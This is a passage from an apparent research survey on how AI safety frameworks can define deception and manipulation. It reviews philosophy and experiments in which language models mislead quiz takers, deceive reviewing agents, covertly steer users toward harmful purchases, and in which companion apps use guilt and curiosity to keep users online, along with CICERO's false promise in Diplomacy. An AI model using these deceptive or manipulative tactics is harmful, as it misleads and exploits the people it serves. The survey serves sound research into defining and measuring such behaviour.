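The password email may have the same structure as the grumpy pedestrian example, and it is a more serious concern for a safety framework. If the forgery is good enough, a careful employee can reason faultlessly and still send her password, because the information she was given is false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* instead derives authority impersonation from a broader strategy called "exploiting weakness". Deference to officials can be a weakness, but an office in which nobody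 trusted the IT department would not function. It is safer for a definition to mention misrepresentation explicitly, as El-Sayed and colleagues do, than to rely on finding a weakness in every victim.

Measuring deception separately is still useful for practical reasons. A successful deceiver has to work out what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent, which a persuader with a good case does not. Targets may also resist one kind of influence but not another. In three of the settings in *Inter-Agent Influence*, one agent tried to get a reviewing agent to approve something it had grounds to reject, such as flawed code. Instructing the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually said that it had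 no bearing on their decision. They were much less resistant to false claims, a difference that a single score for harmful influence would have hidden.

The same experiment also shows that persuasion and deception are hard to separate in practice. The instructions for persuasion forbade fabrication, but 57% of those conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when the agent had no instruction to influence the reviewer. Excluding the persuasion conversations with false claims made little difference to the estimated effect of persuasion. Still, a company that tested persuasion and deception separately would probably find false claims in both sets of results.

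Cohen's view that deception and manipulation partly overlap fits the test cases best. The investment scam is both, the password email is deception and perhaps manipulation, and the companion's pleading is manipulation whether or not anyone believes it. A hazard definition can therefore name both and require only one. Testers can then distinguish the two in their results, and the definition doesn't have to assign every case to a single category.

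### Whether deception works better than honest argument

Liu and colleagues compared a language model with paid human persuaders. They recruited 1,242 people online and assigned 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, a mix of general knowledge questions, trick questions with a made-up option, and forecasts of things like the stock market's next movement. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers; 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

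For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

| Persuader | Arguing for the correct answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
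|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for a wrong one, while human persuaders moved it by about 8 points either way. Claude's lead over humans was also larger when it misled people. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35% when a human did. They chose the correct answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a human did.

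In a second study, the model DeepSeek v3 raised people's accuracy by 8 points when leading them to the truth and lowered it by 17.5 points when misleading them. It was better than the humans from the first study at misleading people, but not significantly better at leading them to the truth.

The quiz can make deception look like the stronger method because scores could fall further than they could rise. Someone who gets 70% right alone can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain and about 22% of the possible loss, which makes truth look roughly twice as effective. That comparison is also slightly unfair, because many correct answers come from knowledge and many wrong ones from guessing, and guesses are easier to change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using questions that people answer correctly about half the time.

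A more basic limit is that the experiment varied which answer the persuader argued for but did not control how it argued. Claude's instructions allowed it to lie throughout and told it to claim that it was helping whenever a quiz taker asked, so it could have invented a fact to support a correct answer. The results therefore compare persuasion towards true and false conclusions, and only indirectly compare honest and dishonest methods.

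Together with the experiments on AI agents and on conspiracy theories, the results suggest that the advantage of deception depends on whether the facts support the persuader's conclusion. A persuader with good evidence has little need to lie, but one without it can invent a stronger case than an honest persuader could make. The requests in *Inter-Agent Influence* all had grounds for rejection, which may be why deception did so much better there. Likewise, Costello and colleagues' instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the case for conspiracy theories far more than the case against them.

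Deception carries a risk that honest argument mostly avoids, since people can catch the deceiver. Over the ten questions, quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 points per question, but showed no clear decline when it argued for correct ones. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer when Claude argued for a wrong one followed its advice on later questions 60% of the time, down from 73%. The rate barely fell for human persuaders in the same situation. One possible reason is that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than humans did. This style seems to explain part of its advantage, but people may lose more trust in a confident adviser when it turns out to be wrong.

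This protects people who deal with the same persuader repeatedly and know enough to catch some of its lies. It does little for the employee, because the password email only has to fool her once. The retired man talks to his false friend for much longer, but he may have no way to catch a lie until he tries to withdraw his money.

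## Manipulation: exploiting weaknesses in how people decide

The pleading companion can keep its user online without getting her to believe anything false. If its method is still objectionable, the problem must be how it influences her decision. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with that influence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their accounts into three rough groups: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure.

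### Bypassing reason

The most popular account goes back to Lawrence Stern, who described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities". The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, in which a message flashes across a cinema screen too fast to notice and makes the audience want a Coke. Real subliminal messages almost certainly have nothing like this power, but if they did, the audience would be acting on an influence it had no chance to consider.

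"Bypass" is hard to define. If it means that the target does no reasoning at all, it excludes almost every case, including that of the companion's user, who is still thinking about whether to log off even though guilt affects her answer. A broader definition that counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons would include far too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk to get better service and dressing smartly for a job interview, which normally nobody would call manipulative.

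One could reply that reason includes fitting emotions, so only unfitting ones bypass it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that asking which emotional appeals are unfitting is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

Another problem is that manipulation may not always bypass or subvert reason. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies. He knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks life would be meaningless without God, so he gives Jacques rational arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows the arguments, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. This seems to be manipulation, even though James needed Jacques to reason well throughout. An evaluator who looked only for damage to the target's reasoning would find nothing wrong with the conversation.

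### Trickery

Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to make people's mental states fall short of the relevant ideals. These ideals apply to attention and emotion as well as belief. People should attend to whatever matters most for the choice, and their emotions should suit the situation. A letting agent, for example, manipulates a tenant's attention by keeping her focused on the monthly rent so that she never asks about the very high heating bills.

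Shakespeare's Iago is the best example. He plants a handkerchief to make Othello suspect his wife of infidelity, then exploits Othello's insecurities until jealousy overwhelms his love for her. Noggle's account explains Othello's false belief, unwarranted suspicion and excessive rage in the same way. It also fits the investment scam, where the retired man develops a false belief about the fund and misplaced affection for the chatbot.

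Supporters of the account disagree about how to judge whether a mental state is faulty. For Noggle, the manipulator must regard it as faulty. Others apply an objective standard. A preacher who terrifies his followers with a nonexistent danger that he sincerely believes in is a manipulator by the objective standard but not by Noggle's. The objective standard is easier to apply to AI because it does not require establishing what a model regards as faulty.

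Emotional blackmail is the hardest case for this account. For example, a man tells his partner he will sulk all weekend if she visits her sister. He means it, she believes him, and she stays at home to avoid a miserable weekend. Her belief is true and her wish is sensible, yet most people would say he manipulated her.

### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills argues that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones because he sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin similarly argues that manipulative influence fails to track reasons, meaning that the manipulator says whatever will work, whether or not it supports the conclusion. This explains what James did wrong. His arguments may have been good, but he chose them for their effect and would presumably have used bad ones if those had worked better.

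However, a barrister also argues for whichever side hires her. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, models likewise argued for or against a conspiracy theory as instructed. A model that argues against a theory only because it was instructed to isn't tracking reasons, even if all its evidence is sound. A strict version of the account would therefore count correcting conspiracy beliefs, one of the most clearly beneficial uses of AI persuasion, as manipulation.

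Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person. They need not intend to mislead. They are indifferent to reasons, much as Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth. The account applies well to companion apps. Suppose a company tests many replies to "goodbye" and keeps whichever one holds users longest. On Klenk's account, the company manipulates users if nobody asked whether the reply gives them a reason to stay, even if nobody chose guilt as a tactic or noticed that the reply relies on it.

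Carelessness of this kind is also common in harmless settings. A restaurant owner who dims the lights so that diners will linger does not consider whether dim light is a reason to linger. Klenk could answer that only some relationships, such as that between adviser and client, require care about reasons. He would then need to say which relationships require it, and whether the relationship between a chatbot and its user is one of them.

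### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is his best option, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, so the doctor didn't coerce him, but the doctor didn't persuade him with reasons either. On the pressure account, manipulation is this kind of influence, which falls between persuasion and coercion.

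The pressure account easily covers the sulking partner, since he attaches a penalty to her visit. It does not cover Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. For this reason, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. Not all pressure is manipulative, either. A colleague who truthfully says that the team will miss its deadline if you take Friday off puts pressure on you, but you would probably want to know.

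Joel Rudinow's solution was to count pressure as manipulation only when it targets a supposed weakness that will make the person unable to resist. Under his final definition, manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers many cases but does not explain why two such different things should share a name. That is a serious defect in a philosophical theory but a much smaller one in a safety framework, which can list two kinds of conduct without showing that they are really one. Felicia Ackerman goes further and suggests that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

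### Two books from 2025

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a single definition will cover everything, and he offers two. He separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for her own good. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

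Sunstein demonstrates manipulation in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He tells the interviewer that he worked on his book for 15 years, that he has two children and two dogs, and that he doesn't know how he will cope if people find the book unconvincing. He then points out that what he just said was manipulation. He also calls manipulation "a form of trickery", which is odd because his plea doesn't hide what he wants or how he is trying to get it.

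The word "respect" in Sunstein's 2025 wording changes what counts as manipulation. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* counts influence as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the same capacity. Smiling at a clerk doesn't engage the clerk's capacity for deliberation, so it would seem to qualify. But it doesn't show the clerk any disrespect, so the 2025 wording excludes it. The drawback is that people can disagree about respect just as they disagree about manipulation. One of Sunstein's test cases is a government that requires frightening pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Someone who finds the pictures manipulative will also say that they fail to respect smokers, so the definition can't settle the disagreement.

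Sunstein also applies the term to "product traps", in which people buy or use something mainly because they would be left out otherwise. He describes research in which students wanted to be paid perhaps $50 or $100 to stay off a social media platform for a month, but would themselves pay to stay off it if everyone else in their group also stayed off. The trap works without anyone telling the students anything, so checking a model's conversations for manipulative messages would not detect it.

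In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) suspects that no definition can capture manipulation. His examples range from flattery and leading questions to wearing people down and overloading them with relevant information. He instead explains manipulation through a comparison, saying that its essence is treating others as if they were machines. A company that tries one farewell message after another until users stop leaving treats them in roughly this way, like an engineer adjusting a dial. The comparison helps explain the concept and resembles Mills's causal levers, but it is less useful as a test because two people reading the same transcript could easily disagree about whether the chatbot treated the user as a machine. Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, since it can ease social friction.

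### What counts as a cognitive vulnerability

Several of these accounts depend on the idea of a weakness, and hazard definitions use it too. It covers two quite different things.

The first kind of weakness is a bias that nearly everyone has, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. People's judgements of a fair price drift towards the first figure they hear, and a small favour makes them feel they owe a larger one. These biases often come from mental shortcuts that usually serve people well. Returning favours is usually a good habit, and so is trusting someone who seems to know more than you do.

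The second kind of weakness comes from a person's state or circumstances, such as grief, loneliness, old age or debt. Grief can cloud a widow's judgement for a few months. Debt may leave a man's judgement intact but give him worse options, so that an appalling loan is his best choice on the day the rent is due. Taking advantage of him is closer to what El-Sayed and colleagues call exploitation, the unjust use of someone's circumstances, which they distinguish from persuasion. Age alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. The retired man in the investment scam might be a former accountant who knows more about funds than the scammers do, and his loneliness is probably more useful to them than his age.

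A definition of manipulation that counts every exploitation of a bias could cover all advertising. Cohen points out that toothpaste contains a white pigment whose only purpose is to suggest cleanliness. Advertisers repeat brand names alongside pleasant images, and credit card companies advertise a low introductory rate next to pictures of happy, elegant customers. Hardly any commercial advertising only states facts, and the rest generally relies on some association or mental shortcut that its audience shares.

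Some writers would accept this result. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and Cohen thinks that manipulating an audience is advertisers' main task. But Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power. Even if Galbraith was right, a hazard category that included toothpaste adverts would not help a safety team decide what to work on. Sunstein, who wants the law to act against manipulation, recommends in *Manipulation* (2025) starting with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's time and money.

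One way to narrow the category is to count only states particular to a person, as the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities partly does. This would include the investment scam and exclude the toothpaste, but it would also exclude a chatbot that very skilfully used ordinary biases to talk healthy, solvent, middle-aged people into terrible decisions.

AI also makes the two kinds harder to separate. Sunstein warns of algorithms with knowledge of each individual's vulnerability. A television advert with the line "only three left" exploits a fear of missing out that most viewers share to some degree. A chatbot could find out in conversation that one customer panics about scarcity while another can't resist flattery, and choose its approach accordingly, even though both biases are universal. It may therefore be better to ask whether the influencer selected a weakness to suit the target than whether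 the weakness is rare.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

An experiment on ordinary adults suggests that the narrow approach would miss a lot. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 people, excluding anyone who reported a physical or mental illness. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems, which were either all purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or all emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every problem had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget, and one with a low initial price and continuing fees.

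Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. A neutral assistant had instructions to help. A manipulative one secretly aimed to promote a particular harmful option. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often participants' preferences changed for the worse or for the better.

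| Assistant | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Emotional problems: worse | Emotional problems: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Switching from one harmful option to another counts as a change for the worse, which partly explains why even the neutral assistant produced so many. It still produced far fewer than the other two assistants.

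The list of tactics made almost no difference to these figures. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm. That is a little too strong, because the assistant without the list was also told to consider the participant's vulnerabilities before each reply. The result does suggest that a developer can't prevent manipulation just by withholding a list of tactics from a model, since GPT-4o did about as well without one.

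When the assistant did have the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to associate the harmful option with good feelings in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It used guilt trips in only 2% and 5%, respectively. It invented information in 4% of replies about purchases and 2% of the others. A test only for threats, guilt and lies would have found little in most of these conversations.

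Few participants seem to have noticed the assistant's hidden aim. In the purchase problems, signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim and 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% of either group mentioned any. Nobody asked them directly, so more may have been suspicious. But at least three-quarters of participants in every group called their assistant helpful.

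The study provides less evidence about who is most vulnerable. People with lower self-esteem tended to make worse decisions about purchases, and people who cared more about reciprocity and social norms tended to do better on the emotional problems. The apparent effects of unemployment and trust in AI were weak enough that they could be due to chance. The stakes were also imaginary, and people spending their own money might be more careful, for example by checking whether the fitness tracker exists.

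### Whether manipulation must be hidden

Sabour's assistants fit the definition of manipulation given by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who describe it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. They call influence covert when the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

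Plenty of manipulation is not hidden in this sense. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone does so openly, and a guilt trip is usually just as obvious to its target. The teenager's parents also know exactly what he intends, which counts against Radim Belohrad's proposal that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden.

The pleading companion can be equally open, since its plea may work even on a user who knows that it is software and sees what it is doing. The user may not know what tests led the company to choose that message, or the psychology that makes it work. But if that made the plea covert, almost all influence would be covert, including a good joke, because people rarely know exactly why a message affects them.

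In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They first audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. Since the tactics appeared after such short conversations, they seem to be normal behaviour for these apps rather than something that develops over a long relationship.

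The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, based on GPT-4, and said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies chosen at random, and the participant could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
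| It needs the user and exists only for her | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user hasn't given it an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say before she goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The reply in the second row is almost the same as the pleading companion's. Nothing in it was hidden, and people who received it stayed about 26 seconds longer than those who got a friendly goodbye. Open emotional pressure can therefore change behaviour, which counts against making covertness part of the definition of manipulation.

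Guilt doesn't seem to be the reason, though. Participants rated their feelings afterwards, and guilt explained none of the extra time or messages for any reply. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that 15 minutes is too short to form the attachment that guilt depends on. Among the people who answered the plea, 54% were polite about it and 21% pushed back, one of them by telling Jessie that it was about to stop existing. Many were probably finishing the conversation courteously, as they would with a person. A user who has confided in the same companion for a year may react quite differently, but we can't tell how from this experiment.

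The comparison also has a weakness in that a friendly goodbye gives the user nothing to answer, whereas all the other replies invite a response. A friend who said "before you go, one more thing" would get a response too. Including a reply that asked an ordinary, sincere question would have helped show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

The most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, was also the least obvious. It worked by arousing curiosity, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. They judged all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply. Their intention to stop using the app was 46 after the neutral reply and 70 after the plea. After the promise of one more thing it was 43, which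 was not statistically different from the neutral reply. A company that tracks cancellations therefore has a reason to stop using the plea but keep using the promise. Regulators who rely on users' complaints would mostly hear about the less effective tactics.

Exposing an influence can also weaken it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics and explained the incentives behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the objective than those of people without the labels. The interface revealed both together, so it is unclear whether disclosing the tactics or the incentives did more.

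Manipulation thus works better when it is covert, but it does not have to be covert. Sunstein (2025) takes a similar position in *Preventing Theft*, saying that some of the worst cases involve hidden influence. A safety framework has good reason to treat secrecy as an aggravating factor. If secrecy were a requirement, a companion app could escape the definition by telling its user that it was about to make them feel guilty.

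### A three-part definition for AI

The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues combines several of these ideas. AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It reaches users in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information".
3. It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

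The first part of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which also appears in their definition of rational persuasion, comes from research on persuasion in general. The second part combines two of the philosophical accounts, since its reference to biases follows Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum and its reference to misrepresentation fits the trickery account. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the covertness requirement in their discussion and note Klenk's objection to it, but they leave it out of the definition, so a companion's open pleading can count as manipulation.

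The third part follows the tradition that treats manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason. El-Sayed and colleagues take from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby a distinction between influence a person is unaware of and influence that stirs up an emotion she is aware of but that goes against her own judgement. The companion's user is under the second kind of influence if she knows she ought to go to bed but stays because she feels guilty.

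This third part also helps keep the definition from covering all advertising. A price of £9.99 exploits a bias, since it looks further below £10 than it is, but it barely worsens anyone's decision about toothpaste. However, the definition sets no threshold for how much a decision must be degraded, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a misleading introductory rate on a credit card counts as manipulation.

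The account of manipulation as pressure fits least well. Suppose a companion app truthfully tells its user that it will delete her saved conversations if she logs off now. The app misrepresents nothing, and her reluctance to lose a year of conversations is not obviously a bias. The app has simply made leaving worse for her. The second part would cover this case only if it mentioned pressure alongside bias and misrepresentation.

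Among the other test cases, the definition covers the investment scam, the password email and the fabricated campaign, all of which misrepresent information. It excludes the conspiracy correction as long as the evidence is accurate and fairly presented. It covers the accurate campaign only if the campaign's omissions amount to misrepresentation. The honest error is an awkward case because, on a natural reading, it meets all three conditions, none of which requires an intent to mislead. The assistant's false statement changes what the user believes, gives her wrong information and leaves her with a worse basis for her decision.

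## Whether deception and manipulation require intent

One way to exclude honest errors is to require that manipulation be deliberate, as Akbulut and colleagues do. An evaluator then has to show that a model acted deliberately, but researchers disagree about whether models have intentions at all.

Some researchers still require intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or invent facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, advises caution with the word "deception" unless experiments show that the model internally represents the facts accurately. By that standard, a transcript alone is weak evidence of deception, because a lying model and a mistaken one can produce the same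 sentence.

Three other proposals try to define deception or manipulation without first settling whether models have minds.

### Looking for a pattern

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An evaluator has to find a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to give people false beliefs, and the outcome that explains it, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The model need not literally have beliefs or goals. For managing risk, Park and colleagues think it is enough to ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

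Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Meta tried to train it to be largely honest. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise, so a change of mind can't explain the deception. Whether or not CICERO wanted anything, its false promise helped it win.

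Park and colleagues' definition is broad enough to include sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right. It also includes imitation, as when a model repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. Repeating the misconception fits the definition because developers train language models to predict text, which is an outcome other than truth. But a person who repeats what everyone around him believes is merely mistaken, so the example seems to fail their own comparison with humans.

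This makes the honest error harder to classify. Park and colleagues distinguish deception from confabulation, in which a chatbot produces false information without such a pattern, so a single honest error is not deception. If the assistant gives thousands of users the same wrong answer because its training text contained it, the error resembles the knuckle example and may count as deception, though the user who loses money would see the same conversation in both cases.

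*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. Whoever fixes the problem needs that explanation. Better training data may remove a misconception, but it probably won't stop a system from making false promises that help it win.

### Defining intent and belief by behaviour

Francis Ward and colleagues keep both intent and belief, but define them by what a system does. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates their 2023 definition of deception, which has three conditions. One agent deceives another about a claim if:

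1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision or action.
2. The second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The first agent does not believe that the claim is true.

An agent believes a claim, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. This definition depends only on how the agent acts and would act, whatever its inner life. For example, a delivery robot that takes a detour believes that the bridge is closed if it would have used the bridge after observing that the bridge was open.

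Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a similar way. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. In terms of expected payoff *U*, she intends the outcome if

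*U*(what she did) ≤ *U*(an alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

The guaranteed outcome must also include nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still have a reason to start the fire if the car's destruction were already guaranteed.

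An invented example shows how the conditions work together. An AI agent sells a used car on commission and has an accurate inspection report. The buyer pays full price if the report shows no crash. She pays less if the agent says the car is crash-free but shows her no report, and she doesn't buy the car if she learns of a crash. The table shows the agent's commission.

| What the agent does | Car is crash-free | Car has crashed | Car has crashed, but the buyer is certain to pay the lower price |
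|---|---|---|---|
| Says "crash-free" and shows the report | £100 | £0 | £80 |
| Says "crash-free" and withholds the report | £80 | £80 | £80 |
| Says the car has crashed | £0 | £0 | £80 |

Suppose the car has crashed and the agent, choosing whatever pays best, says "crash-free" and withholds the report. If the buyer were certain to pay the lower price anyway, admitting the crash would also earn £80 (last column), so the agent chose its action in order to cause the purchase. This meets the first condition, intention. The second is met because the buyer pays as though the car were crash-free and would have walked away had she known otherwise. The third concerns the agent's own belief. If the car were crash-free, the agent would have shown the report and earned £100 (first column), so it isn't acting as though the car were crash-free. All three conditions hold, so the agent has deceived her.

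Now suppose the inspector's report mistakenly shows no crash. The agent shows it to the buyer and earns £100. The agent still intends the purchase, and the buyer still ends up with a false belief, but the agent acts exactly as it would if the car were crash-free, so the third condition fails. This is an honest error because of the agent's belief rather than its intention, since honest sellers also intend to make a sale.

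An agent that says "crash-free" without opening the report is harder to judge. It would say the same thing whatever the report showed, so on a strict reading it does not believe the claim and deceives the buyer if the car has crashed, which fits Carson's definition. But a chatbot that makes up a date may be in the same position, because it might have given that date whatever the truth was. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* excludes hallucinations and bugs when it adapts the definition to algorithms. This is probably necessary, because the three conditions alone may not exclude every such error.

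Ward and colleagues tried their test of intention on GPT-4. They told the model to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple". By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend "apple".

Another trial shows how the test can give a wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have led GPT-4 to recognize what the text was, or to give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing one fact in a prompt usually also changes how the model interprets the rest.

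Beliefs raise a similar problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that what a language model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A tester who reruns a conversation with one fact changed may therefore measure a different belief from the one behind the original answer.

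### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses manipulation that no designer planned. It defines a system as manipulative if the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. It also discusses four factors along which definitions of manipulation can vary.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. For example, a video recommender rewarded for engagement may get more reward by making its users' tastes more predictable. An incentive alone isn't manipulation, because a system with too little data or ability may never learn to act on it.

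A system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This factor separates systematic behaviour from accidents. Systems in training often try unusual actions, and one of them might send a harmful, covert and well-rewarded message once and never again. Without an intent factor, that single message would count as manipulation. However, researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it to require.

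*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The pleading companion's user fits neither description well, since she may resent the guilt trip but could log off at any time.

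*Harm* is the most contested factor. On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to a news recommender requires estimating how a reader's politics would have developed without the recommendations, then judging whether the difference was bad for her. But if harm were ignored and all intentional influence counted as manipulation, the definition would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn.

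The honest error involves harm, and the user is unaware that anything is wrong, but it is not manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' test as long as training did not reward that kind of falsehood and the assistant's plans did not rely on it. The test matches ordinary judgement better than the other two proposals, but it takes more evidence to apply. An evaluator would need to know how the developer trained the system, and Carroll and colleagues point out that most large platforms keep their recommenders secret.

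Ward and colleagues complain that it is "not precisely clear" what it means to act as if pursuing an incentive. Their own test could clarify this. For example, if an app stops pleading once its user is certain to stay, that is good evidence that it was pleading to keep her.

### Manipulation that nobody meant

Carroll and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings gives it an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. They suggest, for example, that models may sound authoritative when they are wrong because a confident tone misled the people rating them. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result, but Liang and colleagues' simulated shop provides some evidence. Training on ratings there made a model much more likely to promise features it knew nothing about.

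Ward and colleagues give an example in which a recommender can earn the same reward for helping a user as for manipulating her. The user likes either comedy or drama. She watches anything that matches her taste, and she also watches addictive videos whether she likes them or not. The recommender earns 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

| What the recommender shows | Does she watch? | Reward |
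|---|---|---|
| Her preferred genre | Yes | 1 |
| The other genre | No | 0 |
| An addictive video | Yes | 1 |

A recommender that always matches a user's taste gets as much reward as one that always shows her addictive videos, so training doesn't favour the helpful one. The designer may never have thought about addiction. By Ward and colleagues' test, both recommenders intend her to watch, because if she were certain to watch anyway, they could show her anything and get the same reward. An evaluator who finds that a system intends to keep people watching therefore also has to look at how it does this before concluding that it manipulates them.

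At least on Carroll and colleagues' definition, a model can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. It must reliably act on the incentive, and its users must be unaware of what it is doing. Park and colleagues' definition covers sycophantic chatbots, because they leave users with false beliefs, but not the addictive videos, which may not give anyone a false belief.

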